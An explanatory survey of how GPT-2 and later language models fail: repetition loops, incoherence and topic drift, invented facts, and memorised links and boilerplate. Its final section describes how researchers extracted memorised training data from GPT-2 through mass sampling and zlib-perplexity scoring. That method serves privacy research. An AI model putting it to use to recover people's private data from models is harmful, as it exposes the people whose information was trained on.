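People repeat themselves for good reasons. A Wikipedia article about military uniforms says that some generals wore "two rows of nine buttons in groups of three" and that others wore "two rows of eight buttons in groups of two". Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, where they argue that models learn to loop from such harmless repetition.

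Researchers took five collections of text, including web pages, legal documents and medical papers, and sorted the documents in each by how often they repeat pairs of words. They then cut each collection into six parts of equal length and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. The more repetitive the training text, the more the model repeated itself under greedy decoding. The models also amplified the repetition in their training text more than tenfold.

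Documents with different amounts of repetition also tend to differ in kind, so a correlation like this could have other causes. Li and colleagues therefore trained models on complete collections using a method called repetition dropout. During training, it randomly hides some of the repeated word sequences, so the model has to predict the next word without using them. The method hides a different selection in each layer of the network and hides nothing when the model later generates text. Repetition in the models' output fell substantially.

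This is better evidence than the success of unlikelihood training, because the objective stayed the same. Li and colleagues also argue that the rival remedies work for the same reason, since they all penalise repetition in the training text. But hiding earlier copies also stops the model from being trained to copy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of a copying mechanism inside the network.

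### Copying inside the network

Researchers have found parts of language models that copy earlier text. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. In the sequence "a b c d e c d e c d e", an induction head at the last "e" attends to the "c" that came after each earlier "e", which makes another "c" more likely.

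Induction heads would explain much of what Xu and colleagues measured. The rule doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it works on random strings, and every further copy gives the head another place to find the same continuation. The rule is also useful, because earlier studies connect induction heads with the ability to pick up a pattern in the input and continue it. GPT-2 needed that ability to translate from a list of sentence pairs.

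Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked instead at neurons, the individual units in the layers between the attention heads. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters, and compared each neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before and after the repetition began. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activity grew as the repetition continued. The last layer had more of them than any other, and a second cluster appeared in the middle of the network.

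Switching these neurons off at the start of a loop cut the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Switching off random neurons had a smaller effect. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem, with the rest unexplained.

They also made the neurons more active in texts that had not been looping. In a text about kitchen sinks, the model finished its sentence, then copied sentences from before the intervention, such as one about how durable stainless steel is. This suggests that the neurons promote copying in general. But making random neurons more active also produced many loops, so a model may start to repeat itself after almost any disturbance.

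It isn't clear how the neurons and the induction heads work together. In Gemma-2B, they clustered in some of the same layers, but in Pythia and Llama their layers did not match closely. Hiraoka and Inui did not test GPT-2.

### Where the explanations conflict

Most of these findings fit one explanation. Human writing repeats names and set phrases, so a model that predicts it well has to learn to copy. Attention heads and neurons do the copying, and they work on any text, including the model's own. With greedy decoding, the model then writes predictable sentences, which are the easiest to copy, and repeats them whenever copying gives the most likely next token.

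Researchers disagree about what causes the repetition. Welleck and colleagues blame the training objective and call the model's probabilities "clearly not correct". Results from Li and colleagues cast some doubt on this. They gave Llama 2, Meta's 7-billion-parameter base model, further training on different sets of instructions and answers. Before this training, 47.8% of the word pairs in its output were repeats. The figure fell to 15.1% after training on Alpaca, a set with little repetition, and rose to 54.1% after training on a more repetitive set made from Wikipedia articles. The two sets also differ in subject and style, but the amount of looping can clearly change a great deal under the same objective.

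The probabilities inside a loop may even be about right, because a perfect predictor would also show self-reinforcement on some collections of text. Suppose one document in 1,000 repeats a sentence forever, and in all the others a sentence has a 10% chance of following itself. At the start, the chance of another copy is about 10%. Only one ordinary document in 1,000 gets through three repeats, so after three repeats the text is equally likely to be of either kind, and the chance of another copy is 55%. After four, it is 92%.

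In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in a small transformer. They trained it to write routes through a simple maze, where a path leads from the start to a junction with five branches, only one of which reaches the goal. A route could return to the start and try again. When one in 1,000 training routes went back and forth endlessly between the start and the junction, the model's probability of returning rose towards 1 as a loop went on. Without those routes, the probability stayed roughly constant.

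GPT-2 may have learned to loop partly from web pages that repeat a line many times. This explanation is less convincing for the model of Xu and colleagues, which was trained on Wikipedia articles that contain hardly any repeated sentences. That model's looping more likely comes from a general tendency to copy names and phrases.

If the probabilities inside a loop are right, the problem arises at the start of the loop, when the decoding rule leads the text into a kind of document that people rarely write. This is closer to the view of Holtzman and colleagues, who argued that decoding should not aim for the most probable text.

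### Whether larger models escape

Holtzman and colleagues also thought that larger models or better architectures were unlikely to solve the problem as long as training rewarded predicting each word, because such training favours "the lowest common denominator" over informative language.

The prediction has held up fairly well for base models under greedy decoding. Li and colleagues tested OPT, a family of models from Meta. Repetition dropped sharply as the models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but further growth reduced it less and less. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, is more than forty times the size of the largest GPT-2 and still repeated itself heavily.

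GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, also looped. In *Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-3 base model, which they list at 175 billion parameters, an opening about Barack Obama's birth in Honolulu. With greedy decoding, the model gave his date of birth and then started the story of his birth again. This is only one text, and the opening contained the words "was born in" twice, which makes repetition more likely. They give stronger evidence for the largest GPT-2. Under greedy decoding, 80% of the four-token sequences in its stories were repeats, compared with 0.4% in stories by people.

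Holtzman and colleagues correctly predicted that size alone would not stop repetition, but they underestimated how much changing the training text could reduce it. Llama 2 became much less repetitive when Li and colleagues trained it on better-suited text, even though this training still rewarded predicting each word. Pipis and colleagues also found several instruction-trained models that hardly looped.

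### Loops in reasoning models

Severe loops returned with reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before they answer. Pipis and colleagues gave nine open models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions and collected 20 responses to each problem at every temperature they tested. They counted a response as looping only if it contained the same sequence of 30 units at least 20 times, because a looser definition had flagged harmless repetition, such as the reuse of a formula.

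Every model looped at a temperature of 0. Among DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen models, the one with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, the one with 7 billion in 49% and the one with 32 billion in 37%. QwQ-32B, a model from the Qwen team that is as large as the last of these, looped in only 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on QwQ-32B's written solutions, looped in 30%. Higher temperatures removed most of the loops in every model.

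If the small model had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly, it would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues blame errors in learning. Their maze shows how such errors can lead to loops. At the junction, the training routes took the correct branch 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. The correct branch was too hard for the model to learn, so it divided the 70% among all five branches, giving each about 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, was then the most probable move. Greedy decoding kept choosing that move and found the goal in 5.5% of the mazes, while picking a branch at random would have found it in 20%.

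Something similar happened when OpenThinker3-1.5B worked on a problem about sorting twelve letters into two-letter words. It began well, then restated over and over that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. Restating a fact is easier than working out the next step of the argument. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had the model and its teacher each continue it five times. The small model looped every time, and the teacher never did. They also drew 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 checked these and found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's and 1 of the small model's.

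Loops can also come from much smaller errors. In another version of the maze, all five branches were equally good guesses, and the model's probabilities were only slightly uneven. But on 80% of return visits to the junction, the model's top choice was the same as on the visit before, so with greedy decoding it kept entering the same dead ends and solved 44% of the mazes. With some randomness, it solved about 99%.

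Raising the temperature breaks loops but does not correct what the model failed to learn. In a version of the hard maze where the training routes also explored wrong branches, the model still needed 67 steps on average at a temperature of 1, while a perfect learner would need 25. Even at temperatures where the small reasoning models no longer looped, they wrote longer solutions than their teacher.

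By contrast, *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant link between a model's size and how often it looped. The team built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles. Their results look different when split by type of loop. In the table, a sentence loop repeats statements and a digit loop repeats numbers.

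| Model | Sentence loops, temperature 0.1 | Sentence loops, temperature 1.0 | Digit loops, temperature 0.1 | Digit loops, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4% | 3.9% | 30.6% | 14.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.1% | 2.1% | 30.4% | 12.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.4% | 2.2% | 21.4% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3% | 2.1% | 25.3% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.1% | 1.3% | 29.6% | 13.4% |
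| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 0.9% | 33.4% | 18.0% |

In both families, the smallest model has the most sentence loops, which agrees with Pipis and colleagues. Only the digit loops of the Qwen3 models increase with size. For sentence loops at a temperature of 0.1, the difference between the two families is larger than any difference within them, so training seems to matter more than size in that case. The two families are about equal in digit loops.

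The results on digit loops also need some caution. Duan and colleagues count a run of repeating digits as a loop if it is longer than 500 tokens, because they say no problem requires more than 500 digits. But one of their printed examples asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros and could count as a loop.

Commercial models did better at their default settings. Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the LoopBench problems when it reasoned first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, nearly always with digits. Neither looped on the 2025 AIME. Their developers have since replaced both 2025 models, but Google's warning about low temperatures in the Gemini 3 guide suggests newer models can still loop.

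Duan and colleagues also studied how sentence loops begin. Before the exact repetition starts, the model repeats the same ideas in different words, and many of its sentences open with "Wait" or "But". Once the loop sets in, the uncertainty of its predictions drops to almost nothing, and it attends more and more to the copies it has just written. The early repetition shows up in the network's internal activity. A simple detector caught 64% to 76% of the loops, on average more than 1,300 tokens before they started, but it also raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of the texts that never looped.

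## Incoherent text and changes of topic in the smallest model

GPT-2 seldom loops when there is enough randomness in the decoding rule, but the smallest model often wrote grammatical sentences that made no sense together. It also changed topic, or even switched to another kind of document, partway through a continuation, although nothing in the prompt called for it.

### Two models continue the same pages

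The fashion blog was one of five web pages that Radford and colleagues gave both the smallest and the largest model to continue. For each page, which was not in the training data, each model received 768 tokens and generated 256 more, using top-k sampling with k = 40.

One passage describes the sights of Muslim Spain, such as the Alhambra in Granada, and stops at a new heading, "Reconquista and Imperial era". The smallest model's continuation never mentions the Reconquista, the conquest of Muslim Spain by Christian kingdoms that ended with the fall of Granada in 1492. It begins with "The era of Muslim Spain", which echoes a phrase from the paragraph above the heading, and places a Spanish Empire in the 9th century BC. In 1050, an emperor of Naples "assumed the title of Emperor of Naples". In the same sentence, the Danube runs from Gibraltar into southern Spain until the Roman army destroys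 it. The emperor's successors include King Alfred II of Sweden, but Sweden has never had a King Alfred.

The largest model's text starts by explaining the heading, as a reference work would, but mistranslates "Reconquista" (reconquest) as "The return to the country". It mentions Castile, Aragon and Granada, which all belong in the story, and correctly identifies Granada as the last Muslim state in Spain and 1492 as the final year. But it first dates the Reconquista to 1092 and 1095, and later has it resume in 1229. A Ferdinand IX wins the Battle of Poitiers in 1189, although Poitiers is in France. The Moors retreat north, although Granada is in the far south. The text dates Saladin's capture of Jerusalem correctly, to 1187, but that event belongs in a history of the Crusades.

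Another passage explains how Pinky, the pink ghost in the arcade game Pac-Man, aims at a point four tiles ahead of the player, and how players fooled it by suddenly changing direction. The passage breaks off at "just as Pinky", and the smallest model continued with "was coming to the left", which is grammatical but doesn't fit the explanation. Its text soon contradicts the passage with the claim that Pac-Man "does not move by turning", and then moves on to what would happen if Pac-Man jumped off a cliff.

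The largest model completed the sentence with "was about to cross the intersection", which fits well. It then added a heading for the yellow ghost, like the page's heading for Pinky. But it called this ghost Buster instead of Clyde, gave the ghosts projectiles, and included an instruction to press the space bar, which an arcade machine doesn't have.

The larger model's sentences fit better with the ones before them, and its text followed the layout of the page more closely. It also got a few more facts right, but both models' histories of Spain were mostly false. Test scores show a similar pattern. On LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word people can guess only after reading at least 50 tokens of context, the smallest model was right 46% of the time and the largest 63%. On a set of factual questions, the smallest model got no more than 1.0% right and the largest only 4.1%.

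A passage about soldiers in the American Civil War shows both incoherence and a change of topic. The smallest model sent a corporal from New York State "home to England", then produced the end-of-document marker and began a Reuters report from Moscow about Syria. A new subject is normal after the marker, but the report soon stopped making sense too, with "U.K.-based Russian state media" among its sources. The largest model stayed with the soldiers and added a biography of a Captain James Dall. Each sentence of the biography would look normal in a regimental history, but together they describe an impossible life. Dall joins the army at about the age of seven, has a brother who is also called James, and later rises from captain to second lieutenant, a lower rank.

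### Guessing the kind of document

Those prompts were hundreds of words long. In 2019, a user of an online forum gave the smallest model the much shorter prompt "Question: what is your name? Answer:". On one of the first few tries, the answer was "Foulplay", followed by "I'm a Guardian Huntress". The rest of the output looks like a gaming forum, with reply counters, the note "~13 min" and a user named TrueBeliever. One post discusses a deck of cards and then breaks into fragments that seem to be card names, such as "Mysticmist Scout".

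The user suggested that the model had learned the conventions of many genres. When a prompt clearly belongs to one of them, the model continues in that genre, though it sometimes switches to another. The text is poor when the prompt resembles none of them.

This genre account fits the way OpenAI trained GPT-2. To predict the next token of a web page, it helps to work out what kind of page it is. An ideal predictor would weigh the possible kinds like this:

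p(next token | text) = Σ p(kind | text) × p(next token | kind, text)

The sum runs over every kind of document. GPT-2 has no explicit list of kinds, so the formula describes what good predictions would look like, not a calculation inside the network. Suppose that, after the question about its name, a gaming forum has a probability of 10% and everything else has 90%. Suppose also that a line with a reply counter is 1,000 times as likely on a gaming forum as elsewhere. Once sampling has produced such a line, the probability of a gaming forum rises to

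(0.10 × 1,000) / (0.10 × 1,000 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 99%

One unlucky draw can therefore determine the rest of the text. Drift can start the same way mid-page, when a low-probability token or a piece of boilerplate makes another kind of document more likely.

The completions of the long prompts from Radford and colleagues are consistent with this account. In all five cases, both models continued the kind of page they were given, at least until the smallest one produced the end-of-document marker. In a separate test, the largest model continued a post about a mint chocolate cake six times. The continuations included lists of ingredients, baking instructions and an anecdote about Christmas morning, all typical of a food blog. Only one changed the subject, to a card with kittens on it.

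*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from GPT-3. The prompt, the opening of a news article, asked whether the reader would rather be outdoors than stuck inside with ringing phones. GPT-3 continued with more questions, such as "Can you leave work at work?", as if the text were a careers quiz, which was plausible from the opening but wrong.

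The account explains the form of a text much better than its content. The Spanish passage was clearly recognizable as a reference article, and the smallest model's text does sound like one, but it still places the Danube in Spain. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See, Pappu and colleagues, 2019) provides a better test because it leaves little doubt about genre. The researchers trained the smallest GPT-2 further on short stories from Reddit, each paired with the prompt that had inspired it, and then had the model write only stories.

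One prompt was about a secret that prolongs the life of England's queen. With top-k sampling at k = 1,000, the model wrote about the Queen and an abandoned plane, which "sat idle at 3:26 PM on a Thursday night". The text is recognisably a story, but it leaves out the secret. See and colleagues conclude that text generated at such high settings lacks common sense, knowledge of the world and coherence across sentences. They did not collect human ratings, so they based this conclusion on reading the stories.

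The same model did much better when it only had to score human writing. The researchers paired each of 1,000 stories with its own prompt and nine others. The model gave the story its highest probability under the right prompt 80% of the time, compared with 40% for a neural network designed for stories and 10% for guessing. They also took the first 15 sentences of each story and made 14 altered versions, each with two neighbouring sentences swapped. The model gave an altered version a higher probability than the original in only 2.2% of cases. Evidently even the smallest GPT-2 could detect a good deal of structure that its own stories lacked. When it writes, it has to continue from text that contains its own mistakes instead of from a coherent human story.

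### Recognising a text or copying its pattern

Another forum user asked whether the smallest model picks up a pattern from the prompt or recalls it from training. The user tested this with Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which many exclamations begin with the name Moloch. Given some lines of the poem, the model continued in the same style and kept using the pattern "Moloch in X!", with a different word for X each time. It did so again when the user gave it that continuation as the prompt.

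The user then changed Moloch to "Lomoch". The model still continued the poem from Ginsberg's altered lines, but after the same change to its own imitation, it produced unrelated text without the pattern. The user concluded that the model had learned the pattern from its training data, which probably included *Howl*, and used it only when the prompt was a strong enough cue. Ginsberg's lines were still recognisable without the name, while the imitation depended on it.

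If this is right, the smallest model relies heavily on resemblance to particular texts. But the result is hard to reconcile with the copying mechanisms of the previous section, which continue a repeated pattern even in random strings. The user wanted to repeat the test with the same settings and with other names to check that the result wasn't noise. Without those repeats, the result is only weak evidence.

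Radford and colleagues observed a related kind of drift in the largest model. They prompted it with the first sentence and a half of the Gettysburg Address, which appears about 40 times in WebText. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced the speech. With pure sampling, it typically followed the speech for 100 to 200 tokens, then departed from it but continued in a similar style.

### Whether vague prompts cause drift

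In *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025) found that vague prompts do not lead to more wandering, although the genre account implies that they should. They first analysed a simplified transformer with a single attention layer, in which a topic is a set of rules about which tokens take priority when the model predicts the next one. They proved that the topic can change only if a lower-priority token occurs more often in the input than every higher-priority token. In this model, a longer input makes a change less likely, and overlap between topics does not make it more likely. They then tested modern language models, where neither longer prompts nor more ambiguous topics appreciably increased changes of topic.

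The result on length agrees with the genre account, since a long prompt leaves less doubt about the kind of document. The result on ambiguity is harder to reconcile with it, but the two don't necessarily conflict. In the proofs, the model always picks its most probable token. A vague prompt may spread the probability over a dozen kinds of document, and the model would then reach the less likely ones only by sampling at random. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez's topics are also not the same as genres.

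Dou and colleagues varied the settings of GPT-3 and found that text unrelated to the prompt became more common, and repetition rarer, as they raised the temperature and the nucleus threshold p, both of which make sampling more random. This suggests that drift depends on the decoding rule as well as on the prompt.

### Counting errors by type

Dou and colleagues also counted errors in news text by four models and by journalists. Each model received the first sentence of an article from January 2020 and continued it for 80 to 145 tokens, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.96. Ten trained annotators read each paragraph without knowing its source. They marked every problem they saw, classified it as one of ten types and explained their choice.

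Each figure in the table is the total number of marks divided by the number of readings. Grover has the same size and design as the largest GPT-2, but its developers trained it on news articles.

| Writer | Paragraphs | Marks per reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 81 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2, largest | 81 | 3.8 |
| Grover | 80 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3 | 206 | 3.0 |
| Journalists | 79 | 2.9 |

These totals make the journalists look worse than they are. Two of the ten types cover technical terms and claims that a reader would have to look up, which are not errors, and both were most common in human articles. The totals also count each error once regardless of length, even when an annotator marked an entire paragraph as a single error. Incoherent or irrelevant text takes up the whole paragraph in one printed example from the smallest GPT-2, while errors cover about two-thirds of the example from the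 largest.

Incoherence, violations of common sense and false statements of well-known facts became rarer as the models grew. Rates of irrelevant text, bad arithmetic and faulty grammar had stopped falling by GPT-3. The smallest GPT-2 contradicted itself less than most of the other models. Dou and colleagues explain that its text was so incoherent and irrelevant that it seldom made a clear statement it could later contradict. The largest model wrote about Captain Dall's career for long enough to contradict itself.

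The figures for irrelevant text need some caution because annotators also marked this error most often in the journalists' articles, where many of the marked passages were probably harmless. One of the researchers later checked 160 marks, half from human articles and half from the GPT-3 setting with the fewest errors. Only 9% of the marks on human text appeared to be real errors, compared with 48% for GPT-3. Some of the false alarms in the human articles were links and advertisements left in the middle of the text. When GPT-2 reproduces such boilerplate, a reader may mistake it for a change of topic.

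### From repetition to invention

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what language models write when they run out of knowledge. For example, they asked for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. They used greedy decoding for most tests and sorted each answer into correct, repeated or invented.

Small models mostly repeated earlier answers, while larger models invented new ones. The clearest evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models that differ in size but share the same training data. When the researchers left out the number 25, so that the models could stop at any point, the average number of repeated answers fell from 16.4 in smaller models to 9.7 in larger ones, while invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Longer training and instruction training had similar effects.

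The same sequence appeared in reverse within a single text. Pythia-12B usually began with correct answers, then gave invented ones, and finally repeated itself. Ivgi and colleagues compared this order with random orders for every combination of model and dataset they tested, and chance could not explain it.

The smallest GPT-2 doesn't seem to fit this pattern, because its history of Spain contains many invented facts and no loops. The decoding rule probably explains most of the difference. Ivgi and colleagues found that a higher temperature led to less repetition but more invented facts, and Radford and colleagues sampled from 40 tokens at each step. Sampling made the small model produce new text even when it had learned little about the subject.

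A base model can also finish a list by changing topic, since it often has no natural way to stop after the last correct answer. When Ivgi and colleagues gave base models three examples in which a short list ended and a new one began, Llama 2 and Llama 3 often moved on to another list instead of inventing more answers. Pythia did so only slightly more than before.

The researchers also asked the models for works by people who don't exist, such as a manga artist named Haru Tanemura. Invented answers made up about 15% of the output of Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% for larger ones. Invented answers are harder to notice than nonsense, because a reader can dismiss King Alfred II of Sweden at once but would have to look up a plausible title by a plausible artist.

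### The dispute over understanding

Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur, argued in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020) that failures like these show a lack of understanding. Marcus granted that GPT-2 was fluent, often kept to its topic and characters, and handled typing errors well, but wrote that it couldn't keep track of what happened in a very simple story. It gave a total of five when prompted with two trophies on a table and one more, and 24 cookies when prompted with four plates holding one cookie each.

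GPT-2's knowledge of where languages are spoken was patchy. It continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and it was also right about Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. Of five smaller or less prominent places, it was right only about Figueres, in Spain. It gave Creole for the Greek island of Mykonos and English for Hamburg. When Marcus repeated a question about a man from Delphi, the answers were Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic". Marcus concluded that GPT-2 had learned that the name of a language should come next, but could not reliably predict which one.

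Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had told *The New Yorker* that predicting the next word perfectly would amount to understanding. Marcus disagreed, because people constantly understand sentences they could not have predicted. Shakespeare's audience may not have expected a comparison to a summer's day, but could still follow it. For Marcus, understanding means working out what has happened, and prediction is only part of that. GPT-2's predictions were far from perfect, so the two positions do not conflict in its case.

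According to Marcus, Facebook's chief AI scientist replied that the problem was specific to numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network to handle. This doesn't explain the mistakes about languages, or why GPT-2, given the premises that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives there, generated the conclusion that Peter hadn't known Susan was a ghost.

The blogger nost (2021) gives a better reply in the unfinished essay *larger language models may disappoint you*. The people who wrote the training text were often ignorant or joking, and a model that learns to continue such text has to imitate their mistakes. A bad answer may therefore mean that the model misidentified the kind of text it was continuing rather than that it lacked the ability. To find out what a model can do, nost recommends training it on the task, much as a researcher puts food at the end of a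 maze to see whether a mouse can find its way. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 with only examples in the prompt did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been trained on those tasks.

This reply is convincing for the ghost, which would be a good twist in a story, but less so for the trophies. People nearly always write the sum of two and one as three, so a model that could add would give "three" a high probability in almost any genre.

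The forum user who tested *Howl* also gave the smallest model a task with little ambiguity. The prompt contained 20 questions of the form "Is a … good?", with nouns such as "humour" or "corruption" taken from a dictionary of positive and negative words. Half the answers were yes and half were no. The model then had to answer one more question. It wrote "No" 37 times out of 40, and its answers were no better than chance.

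Even this doesn't prove the model couldn't tell good from bad. Someone who later tried a similar test on a GPT-2 model of unstated size reported only a couple of mistakes and found that markers between the parts of each question seemed to help. See and colleagues' story experiments also show that the smallest model could recognise more than it could write. Marcus was right that GPT-2's answers were unreliable, but a bad continuation is weak evidence about what a model has learned.

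Current models answer questions like those about the trophies and cookies correctly. Because these models still build on next-token prediction, their success counts against Marcus's conclusion that GPT-2's limits were a reason to turn to different approaches. It doesn't show that Sutskever was right about prediction alone, since the models also receive a great deal of further training. The prediction by nost that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning has also turned out to be wrong.

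### What current models write without a topic

A chat model usually responds to a vague prompt with a question about what the user wants. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, found that "Let's think step by step" often led to a short question about what to think through. This behavior depends on the chat template, the hidden formatting that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Without the template, the same models continue the text, as GPT-2 did.

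Kwon and Zou removed the template from 16 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. They used 36 prompts that name no topic, such as "Actually," or a lone punctuation mark, and collected 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens from each model. Most of the texts were coherent, and their topics included law, cooking and archaeology.

The most common subjects differed between families of models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Meta's Llama models leaned towards literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek's models wrote about religion in 4.6% of their texts, more than any other family, and Qwen's often produced multiple-choice exam questions. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's training data contained many such exams. These differences fit the genre account, which predicts that a model's training data will determine what kind of document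 it writes when the prompt doesn't.

A model's favourite subjects are weak evidence of its ability. GPT-OSS hardly ever wrote about law, but Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the others on legal tests. Each text in the study had only one subject label, so the results can't show how often a text changed subject halfway through.

Loops still occur in this kind of writing. Kwon and Zou counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repetition filled at least 5% of the text. This happened in 1.9% of DeepSeek's texts and 10.3% of Qwen's. In more than 96% of these cases, the repetition continued until the text reached the length limit.

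Models also show common preferences when a user offers them a free choice. For *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), researchers told 20 models to write about anything they wanted, in any format, and collected 20 texts from each. The share of essays varied greatly between models, but the models tended towards the same abstract keywords. The researchers then gave each model the same instruction with an empty computer workspace, web search and up to ten turns. Some models browsed the web without an obvious purpose, while others researched a single subject or wrote fiction and poetry. The more capable models often drew mathematical pictures.

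## Web addresses nobody asked for

GPT-2 sometimes inserted a link when the prompt gave no reason for one, like the long address on the Australian broadcaster's site in one of the whale stories. Some of these links are memorised, meaning the model reproduces an address from its training data character for character. Others are invented but have the correct form. A reader can't easily tell the two apart, and clicking on the link doesn't always help.

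### What text extraction left behind

Links are common in the kind of text GPT-2 learned to continue. News articles link to related stories, forum users cite their sources, and people paste whole log files into public pages. The programs that extracted WebText removed much of the clutter around articles, but some of it stayed. In the test pages that Radford and colleagues printed, the heading "Reconquista and Imperial era" is still followed by "edit" in square brackets, a button label from wiki pages. The smallest model also wrote such leftovers. Its unexpected report from Moscow soon turns into the caption of a photo that doesn't exist, in which a man "(R), right, gestures" beside a political analyst.

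The clearest evidence that GPT-2 learned boilerplate comes from two teams that could check its output against WebText, its training data. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, found that it occasionally copied passages of more than 1,000 words. One copied passage consists of a payment form's error messages, about checking a tax identifier and entering a five-digit billing zip code, followed by a notice from the security company McAfee. Such text appears in identical form on many pages, and the researchers suspect that this repetition causes the long copies. One passage that GPT-2 copied occurred 176,424 times in WebText.

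Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, found many copied lists of headlines from The Hill, an American political news site. Nearly all start with two words run together, separate the headlines with vertical bars, and include the words "ADVERTISEMENT" and "MORE" in capitals. GPT-2 learned to predict the capitalized words just as it learned to predict the headlines.

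### Telling memory from invention

The best sign that a model has memorised a link is a part that nobody could guess. The address of a Reddit discussion, for example, contains an identifier of six letters and digits. There are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible identifiers, so a model that writes the right one with the right title has almost certainly memorised it. An address made up of a well-known site, a date and a few words from a headline is much weaker evidence, because a model can combine those parts without having memorised the address.

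GPT-2 puts together web addresses of its own. McCoy and colleagues collected all the words in the largest model's output that never occur in WebText. The most common type was technical, which included web addresses, parts of addresses and terms from computer code. Human-written pages contained about half as many new words of this type. To build them, GPT-2 must have learned several operations, such as adding "www" or "com", joining words with dots or underscores, and changing capitals to lower case. The count combines addresses with code, so we can't tell from it how many links GPT-2 invented. The researchers printed none of the addresses, in case any led to a harmful site.

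Whether a link works is a poor test of whether GPT-2 memorised it. Carlini and colleagues found several addresses in the model's output that led to live pages, but they didn't count them as memorised because they couldn't find where the model had got them. A memorised address can also be dead, because pages disappear after a model has learned their addresses. The team recovered text from GPT-2 that had since vanished from its original page and survived only in Google's stored copy.

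Some strings remain unexplained even after a search. One sample contained a run of base-64, which encodes data as letters and digits. It decodes to what looks like the location of an image file. The string seems too orderly to be an accident, but the researchers could not find its source.

### Searching 600,000 samples for memorised text

Carlini and colleagues wanted to know whether outsiders could recover private information from a language model. They chose GPT-2 because its training data came from public web pages, so recovering it would do little harm. OpenAI had also not released the full dataset, so the researchers could not accidentally use it in their attack.

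"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" sampled 600,000 texts of 256 tokens each from the 1.5B model. A third of the texts had no prompt and used top-k sampling with k = 40. Another third also had no prompt, but the temperature started at 10 and fell to 1 over the first 20 tokens, which made the openings more varied. The rest continued the first five to ten tokens of pages from Common Crawl.

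Nobody can search the web by hand for 600,000 texts, so the researchers needed a way to pick out those that might be memorised. A model gives a memorised text a high probability, and therefore a low perplexity. But repetitive text also has a very low perplexity, and when the team ranked the texts by perplexity alone, most of those wrongly flagged as memorised were repeated strings, such as "I love you" over and over.

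They solved this problem with zlib, an ordinary compression program. It shortens a file mainly by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies, and it knows nothing about what was in WebText. A loop therefore shrinks to almost nothing, while a long list of random identifiers hardly shrinks at all. If GPT-2 finds a text easy to predict and zlib finds it hard to compress, the model has probably stored it. The score is

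score = log(perplexity) / size after compression

and the lowest scores are the most suspicious. The values in this table are made up to show how it works.

| Text | Perplexity | Compressed size in bits | Score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loop | 1.2 | 240 | 0.76 |
| New prose | 12 | 4,400 | 0.56 |
| Memorised page | 1.2 | 4,400 | 0.04 |

By perplexity alone, the loop and the memorised page would tie. Dividing by the compressed size moves the loop behind even the new prose.

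The team also tried other comparisons, such as the perplexity of the same text under a smaller GPT-2 or after changing all its letters to lower case. Three sets of texts and six scores gave 18 rankings. The team took 100 texts from the top 1,000 of each ranking and searched Google for exact matches. OpenAI then checked the results against WebText. Of the 1,800 texts, 604, or about a third, contained memorised text.

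The zlib score found far more memorised text than perplexity alone. Among the texts written without a prompt at ordinary temperature, it raised the number of memorised texts from 9 in 100 to 59. Among those that continued web pages, the number rose from 39 to 67. But zlib mostly found common text, such as news headlines and software licences. Only one of its finds contained a long random string, while comparison with the smallest GPT-2 found 13. That method finds rare text better because the small model has usually not memorised it.

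The researchers sorted the 604 texts by hand. These are the categories with at least ten texts.

| Category | Texts | Category | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and international news | 109 | Contact details | 32 |
| Log files and error reports | 79 | Computer code | 31 |
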